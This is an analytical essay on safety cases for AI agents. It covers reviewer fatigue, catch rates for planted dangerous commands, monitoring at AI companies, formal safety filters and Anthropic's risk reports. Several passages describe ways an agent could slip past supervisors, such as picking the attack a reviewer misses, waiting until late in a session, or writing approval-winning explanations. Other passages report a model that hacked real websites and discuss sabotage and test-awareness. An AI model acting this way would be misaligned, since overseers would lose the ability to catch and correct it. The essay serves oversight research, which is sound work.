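User satisfaction is a poor substitute for testing. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in which some users' beliefs or actions drifted from reality or from their own values. Those users rated the conversations favourably. A company that tracked only user ratings could see them improve while its users became worse at judging the system.

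A clean record is also limited evidence of future safety. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if a system has run for n hours without a failure, and engineers know nothing else about it, its chance of surviving another n hours is about even. If they were already 95% confident that it had no faults, the same record makes another 10n hours without a failure likely. A company can use this reasoning to extend its confidence year by year. But the calculation assumes that the future will resemble the past, and a workforce that is slowly losing its skills breaks that assumption without causing any failures at first.

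### Who monitors the supervisor of an AI agent?

Recent monitors for language-model agents mostly track the agent. *ProbGuard* (2025) estimates the probability that a run will stay safe from its current state, and intervenes when this falls below a threshold the user sets. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends this kind of early warning where harm would be severe and irreversible. The approach resembles confidence-aware prediction, but it predicts a machine's behavior rather than a person's. If the agent's fallback is to ask a person for approval, safety still depends on whether that person is paying attention.

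Asking a reviewer to check actions more often can make her less attentive. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this fatigue and finds that beyond some point, sending her more actions makes the system less safe. For example, suppose she catches 80% of the dangerous actions she sees when she gets 20 requests a day, but 30% when she gets 100. If the 20 riskiest requests include 70% of all dangerous actions, she stops 56% of them. If the software sends her 100 requests that include 95% of the dangerous actions, she stops only 29%. Turan also models an attacker who sends many requests to tire her out. These results come from a model and need to be tested with real reviewers, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment did catch fewer dangerous commands late in a session.

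*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) argues that developers should measure whether overseers detect problems and intervene well, how long they take, how heavy their mental load is and whether the system recovers. Some of these measurements could be made in real time. Suppose an attentive supervisor answers a prompt within three seconds 10% of the time, and an inattentive one 50% of the time. As with the drifting pedestrian, three quick answers in a row would lower the agent's confidence that she is attentive from 95% to 13%. The agent could then stop until someone else takes over. But response times can be misleading, because an expert may answer quickly when the request is simple, and a bored supervisor can learn to wait four seconds before answering.

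People at AI companies see very little of what agents do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flagged transcripts first, so even if reviewers judge those 50 well, they learn little about the problems that never reach them.

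Pistillo and colleagues propose planting flaws in agents' work to measure how many the AI monitors and human reviewers catch, and recording how long reviews take. A company that gave its reviewers five planted flaws a week would have 260 results after a year. Even if the reviewers caught them all, their miss rate for such flaws could be slightly above 1%, by the 3/n rule. They might also look harder than usual once they knew that about one transcript in eleven was a test. Planting fewer flaws would affect their behaviour less, but the company would take longer to notice if they stopped paying attention.

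## How should a safety case for advanced AI handle its assumptions about people?

A safety case that relies on supervisors should treat their catch rate as a claim that could turn out to be false. Take a company whose AI agents carry out a million actions a month, each of which a person has to approve. The company argues that at most ten dangerous actions a month will take effect, because:

1. The agents take no more than a million actions a month.
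2. No more than one action in 10,000 is dangerous, which makes 100 a month.
3. Supervisors stop at least 90% of the dangerous actions.

The company adds a fourth claim, that it can recover from ten dangerous actions a month.

The third claim is the response assumption. If the supervisors catch 13.6% of the dangerous actions, as the testers did in Anthropic's planted-command experiment, about 86 of every 100 get through. If they catch 5%, as the testers did late in a session, 95 get through.

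This company should probably expect something closer to the lower figure. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the median decision with the ordinary approval prompt took about 16 seconds. At that pace, a million approvals would take about 4,500 hours, or 28 people working full time. Each reviewer would reach the fiftieth prompt within the first 15 minutes of the day.

### Writing the assumption down

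An entry for the third claim might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | Supervisors stop at least 90% of dangerous actions before they take effect |
| Conditions | Trained staff, the current approval screen, at most 200 prompts per person per day |
| Evidence | Results from 100 dangerous commands a month that the company plants among the real ones |
| Defeaters | Supervisors recognise the planted commands, stop reading late in the day, or have turned on automatic approval. Real dangerous actions look more ordinary than planted ones |
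| Owner | A named manager who can stop the agents and isn't responsible for how much work they finish |
| Withdrawal | Supervisors miss 18 or more planted commands in a month, or the agent, the screen or the workload changes |

Meeting the claim's conditions is expensive. If nobody may see more than 200 prompts a day, the company needs about 250 supervisors instead of 28.

The threshold of 18 misses is a compromise. A team that catches 90% of planted commands on average will reach it in only about 1% of months, so false alarms are rare, while a team that catches 80% will reach it in 73% of months. When a team reaches the threshold, the company has to stop the agents or restrict them to work that is safe without approval.

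Each defeater needs its own check. The company can compare catch rates in the first and last hours of the day, and it can look up who has turned on automatic approval. It is harder to find out whether real dangerous actions look more ordinary than planted ones, because the company may never learn about the real ones that supervisors miss.

The owner matters because evidence is useless if nobody looks at it, like Uber's recordings of its test drivers.

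### What could make up for a low catch rate?

With a catch rate of 13.6%, the company can still meet its limit of ten if the agents attempt fewer than 12 dangerous actions a month, or about one in every 86,000 actions. The second claim then has to be almost nine times as strong. By the 3/n rule, the company would need to observe about 260,000 actions without a dangerous one to support it, up from 30,000. Someone also has to judge whether each of those actions was dangerous, so human error can affect the evidence for the second claim too.

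The company has several other options:

| Option | Dangerous actions that take effect each month | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Use a worst-case set, in which supervisors may approve anything | Up to 100 | The agents must be ten times safer to meet the limit |
| Bound the error, by taking the 76% catch rate of the best interface tested and subtracting 20 points for harder real cases | Up to 44 | Twice as much time per decision, repeated trials, and a margin that is itself a guess |
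| Add an automated check like Anthropic's | About 11, or 10 with supervisors as well | The check blocks some safe work and needs its own evidence |
| Limit the stakes, for example by keeping deleted files for 30 days | Still 86, but the company can undo some of them | Storage and delay, and no help with leaked secrets |
| Narrow the claim to 100,000 actions a month | About 9 | The company gives up nine tenths of the work |

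Under the worst-case set, supervisors catch nothing, which adds only 14 dangerous actions to the 86 that get through at the testers' catch rate. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report from a University of Pennsylvania workshop, recommends a similar approach for systems that interact with people. Designers must assume that users will make mistakes and try to game the system, and the system should not cause harm whatever users do. Assuming the worst is a good starting point for actions that nobody can undo. A company can still employ supervisors, but it shouldn't count on them in the calculation until it has measured what they catch.

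If the company wants to keep all million actions, an automated check reduces the number most. But 11 is only an estimate from planted commands, and an earlier version of Anthropic's check did worse on real cases. That version's false alarms would also block about 4,000 of the company's ordinary actions a month. Adding people to the check helps little, since they tend to miss the same commands as the automated check. A safeguard that doesn't depend on how a command looks is more likely to fail independently of both. For example, an agent without the password to the customer database can't delete it, however innocent the command looks.

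Automated safeguards can also stop working without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes how a setting meant for internal use turned off both the blocking and the logging of dangerous requests. Anthropic later had an AI model search the affected conversations. Staff read the 62 flagged ones that came neither from its own teams nor from deliberate testing, and found no clearly concerning misuse. But Anthropic acknowledged that, before April 2026, an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors. While the filters were off, safety depended on how contractors chose to behave, and apparently nobody had decided to rely on that.

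The last two options also depend on assumptions about how people will respond. Keeping deleted files for 30 days helps only if someone notices the loss within that time. A limit of 100,000 actions works only if employees don't get around it. Many Claude Code users turn off their permission prompts, so the company should enforce such a limit in software.

### When the system can choose the response

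A catch rate measures how often supervisors stop the dangerous actions that a tester chose. Suppose an agent could leak a customer list in ten different ways, and its supervisor would recognise nine of them. If the agent picks one at random, she stops it 90% of the time, but if it can predict her, it picks the tenth and she never stops it. An agent that predicts her correctly half the time and otherwise picks at random would be stopped 45% of the time. A test that used all ten ways equally often would give a catch rate of 90% for all three agents.

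The agent can also influence her decision, because it writes the explanation she reads and chooses when to ask. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught far fewer dangerous commands late in a session, so an agent could avoid most of the catches just by waiting until then. It wouldn't need to be persuasive, and it might not even need a plan, because training that rewards approval can teach an agent habits that get requests approved.

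In the bound P(harm) ≤ δ + P(A fails), the chance that assumption A fails depends partly on what the system does. Average results from earlier agents may therefore not carry over to a more capable one, even if the supervisors haven't changed.

A company can partly deal with this by having a red team, or an AI trained for the purpose, choose the planted commands and write the explanations. It should then use the lowest catch rate for any tactic, not the average. But the results are reliable only while the red team is at least as good as the agent at getting past supervisors. The claim should therefore specify a level of agent capability above which the company will stop relying on the claim.

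Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), a report on the model Claude Mythos Preview, includes an assumption about how staff will respond to the model's explanations. When staff investigate strange behaviour, Anthropic expects that the model "would not succeed at convincingly justifying such behaviors" if the behaviour is blatantly wrong. That seems reasonable, but Anthropic also says that it did not evaluate how well these investigations catch misaligned models, and that the investigations may miss subtler problems.

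### Guarding against every plausible response

Bajcsy and Fisac propose dealing with influence differently, by analysing the person and the AI as one feedback loop. Each output changes what the person knows and does, and the person's response changes what the AI can safely do next. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food in a microwave. A filter that only looked for harmful words would allow the advice "Put it in a bowl", but the child may choose a metal bowl. The chatbot should therefore mention a microwave-safe bowl before the child chooses one.

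They define safety as continuing to meet a person's critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined. The AI may trade her preferences against one another, but it must always meet these needs. To check this, it does three things:

1. It keeps an internal picture, z, of the conversation, the person and the world around her.
2. It uses z to work out H(z), the set of things she might plausibly do next.
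3. It calculates whether it could still avoid failure if she always chose the worst response in that set.

In simplified form, the calculation is

V(z) = max over a, min over h in H(z), of min{ m(z), V(z′) }

where a is the AI's next output, h is the person's response and z′ is the AI's picture afterwards. The safety margin m(z) is negative when the AI judges that a critical need may have gone unmet. If V(z) is zero or more, the AI has some way to stay safe whatever she plausibly does.

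A system that always followed the safest policy would be of little use, so Bajcsy and Fisac add a filter. Before each output, the filter checks whether a fallback policy could still keep the person safe afterwards. If not, it substitutes a safer output.

A supervisor on her two-hundredth approval prompt might plausibly approve it without reading it. Under this rule, the filter would therefore stop the agent from asking to delete a database permanently, since one plausible answer leads to a loss that the agent can't undo. The agent could still ask to move the database to an archive.

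This also makes predicting her much less useful to the agent. If the filter always treats approval as possible, the agent gains nothing by choosing the words most likely to get it. Bajcsy and Fisac similarly argue that predictions are harder to exploit for manipulation when they include all plausible behaviour without ranking it by likelihood. They add that such predictions protect people who behave in unusual ways.

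But what counts as a failure, and which human responses count as plausible, both depend on the AI's understanding of the situation. The theorem keeps the AI out of only those situations it recognises as failures, and a chatbot may not realise that it has hurt someone. Bajcsy and Fisac show examples, which they call anecdotal, of GPT-4 recognising household hazards when asked. Designers may also exclude reckless acts from the set of plausible responses when the AI believes the person knows the consequences. If the chatbot wrongly believes that the child knows about metal in microwaves, it will not consider that the child might use the metal bowl, and so may not give the warning.

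A very wide set of possible human responses would rule out almost all useful advice, because almost any advice could lead someone to harm. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to generate a range of possible responses. This would probably produce better sets than a designer could write by hand, but a generated sample, like recordings of drivers, can miss the rare response that matters.

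They expect such methods to give only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which leaves room for rare disasters. When they published the proposal in 2024, these filters existed only for physical systems such as robots. They also expect the assurances to improve as AI models do, which is plausible if the filter's model of people improves at least as fast as the agent's ability to influence them.

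### Can guaranteed safe AI include people?

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers of highly capable systems to give quantitative guarantees similar to those for aircraft and nuclear plants. In their approach, a safety specification says which effects are acceptable, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof may instead establish an upper limit on the probability of failure.

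For the company's agents, the specification might be that nobody permanently loses a database they need. The world model then has to describe what supervisors do, because their decisions affect whether the database survives. Dalrymple and colleagues say the model should include every effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

They point out that a self-driving car's record of a million safe miles may stop applying once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They treat this as a reason not to rely on tests alone. An explicit model at least shows other people what the developer has assumed.

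There are two main ways to represent a supervisor in such a model. The first is to assign her a catch rate. If the assumed rate is 90%, a verifier can confirm that the expected number of dangerous actions getting through is at most ten, but the proof can be valid even when the true number is 86. The second is to include every decision she might make, without assigning probabilities. The proof then holds even if she approves everything, but the rest of the system has to prevent the harm.

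The obvious objection is that nobody can write a model of people that is both accurate and narrow enough to be useful. *Science of Safe AI* adds that formal verification has serious trouble with large systems and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. Whether an explanation misleads a supervisor is one such property. Bajcsy and Fisac expect only statistical assurances, which also suggests that strict proofs about chatbots are a long way off.

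Dalrymple and colleagues address some of this. Their framework allows probabilistic limits as well as strict proofs, and developers can use several world models and specifications when they are unsure which is right. They argue that testing also depends on strong assumptions, such as that the AI will meet similar inputs in use and doesn't behave differently when it recognises a test. They compare the present with the early days of bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory helped reduce the rate to below 0.4% per decade.

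Models of people are harder to rely on than models of steel, because people can change their behaviour when a system depends on it. Guaranteed safe AI looks most promising where the developer can assume very little about people and still have a useful product. For example, an engineer might prove that an agent can never permanently delete a file, no matter who approves the request. For a chatbot that gives advice, a cautious model would include users who believe and act on anything it says, so few useful answers would qualify as safe.

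### What do Anthropic's risk reports assume about its staff?

Anthropic has published a series of reports on the risk that its models will act against the company's interests, for example by sabotaging safety research. In the first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk was "very low, but not fully negligible". Later reports make human oversight an explicit condition. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, describes harm as highly plausible if models do important technical work with very little human oversight.

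The April 2026 report on Mythos Preview describes that oversight. Anthropic writes that its staff "do not blindly trust the outputs" and usually review the model's work. It reasons that they have an incentive to look for the model's common mistakes because they know what those mistakes are. People also review code before it enters the company's shared codebases, which covers most of the important code for building models and running infrastructure but only some research code.

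In assessing the risk that a model might quietly do poor work on safety research, Anthropic rates staff's limited trust in the model as a moderate contribution to its confidence, and monitoring as a weak one. Staff's familiarity with a model's mistakes is a good reason to expect some caution, but it doesn't show what share of subtle errors they would catch. Anthropic could estimate that share by planting errors in research results and checking how many of them staff find.

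The conditions behind the assumption are also changing. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. An employee who spends a tenth of her week reading could see about a fifth of it. If errors were spread evenly, she would catch only about a fifth of them, even if she caught every one she saw. Choosing what to read can improve on this, and employees are building tools to keep track of their agents.

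According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026), the team behind Claude Code is already trying to spend less time on manual review without causing more regressions (features that stop working) or production incidents. It combines automated checks and AI reviews with human approval that depends on the risk of a change. This is a sensible use of scarce attention, and regressions and incidents are good measures of ordinary mistakes. But a flaw that an AI had hidden on purpose might cause neither for a long time.

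Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" in August, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Its new argument has eight claims. A LessWrong post, *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, identifies the first as the most important: that models are unlikely to be able to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Several of the other claims rely on the absence of such evidence as a good sign, so they are weaker if the first is wrong.

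The post describes a chain of four steps for many of the harms that Anthropic could still reverse. A misbehaving model would probably try more than once, some attempts would happen where Anthropic is monitoring, Anthropic would detect at least one, and it would then limit the damage. If each step had a 90% chance of holding given the ones before, the chain would hold about 66% of the time. The last two steps depend partly on staff, but the four limitations that Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists alongside its main argument all concern the models, including their covert abilities and awareness of tests.

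Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questions whether Anthropic would notice misbehaviour. He writes that in one evaluation a model had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a large review of past records, begun after a security failure at OpenAI. This is a direct counterexample to the idea that staff would notice something so serious at the time, though it doesn't show how often Anthropic misses things.

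Outside reviewers have had limited means of checking such assumptions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, describes itself as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. A review like this can find gaps in the reasoning, but it can't measure how carefully employees read an AI agent's work.

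METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that an earlier judgement about what a model could do rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic employees. Even if Anthropic had picked the 16 at random and all of them had agreed, about 17% of their colleagues might have disagreed.

### Renewing or withdrawing the case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "balanced, integrated and grounded" argument that covers the whole system around an AI. The approach, developed at the University of York, suits assumptions about human responses because how often supervisors catch errors depends on much more than the model. The company's safety case would cover staffing, prompt volume and screen design as well as the agents' error rate, so a manager would have to reopen it before halving the number of supervisors.

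The case also has to change as evidence arrives. Anthropic carried out a new 24-hour alignment review of Mythos Preview before using the model more widely inside the company. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour appeared only afterwards, in monitored use. The institute argues for releasing systems in stages, monitoring them live and requiring new authorisation at intervals.

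The company could apply this by starting with 100,000 actions a month. If its estimate of one dangerous action in 10,000 is right, about ten would take effect even if supervisors caught none. During this stage, it could plant commands and measure how many supervisors catch. It would move to a million actions only if they caught 90% at the workload planned for that stage, since a good result with few prompts is weak evidence of performance with many. Permission would expire every three months unless the owner supplied new results, and it would not carry over to a new version of the agent.

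Withdrawing permission is harder than granting it, because people have come to depend on the agents by then. Mowshowitz expects that if an AI company crosses one of its own risk thresholds in a way that seems harmless, the company will change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. He accepts that companies should sometimes relax their rules, but wants much stronger reasons for doing so when a decision is already pending. Anthropic's August report includes updated thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons.

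The same pressure would affect the limit of 18 missed commands. If supervisors missed 20 in the week before a major product launch, someone would probably argue that the planted commands were unfair. The company can prepare for this by having an outsider approve the commands before anyone sees the results, and by authorizing the owner to stop the agents during the dispute.
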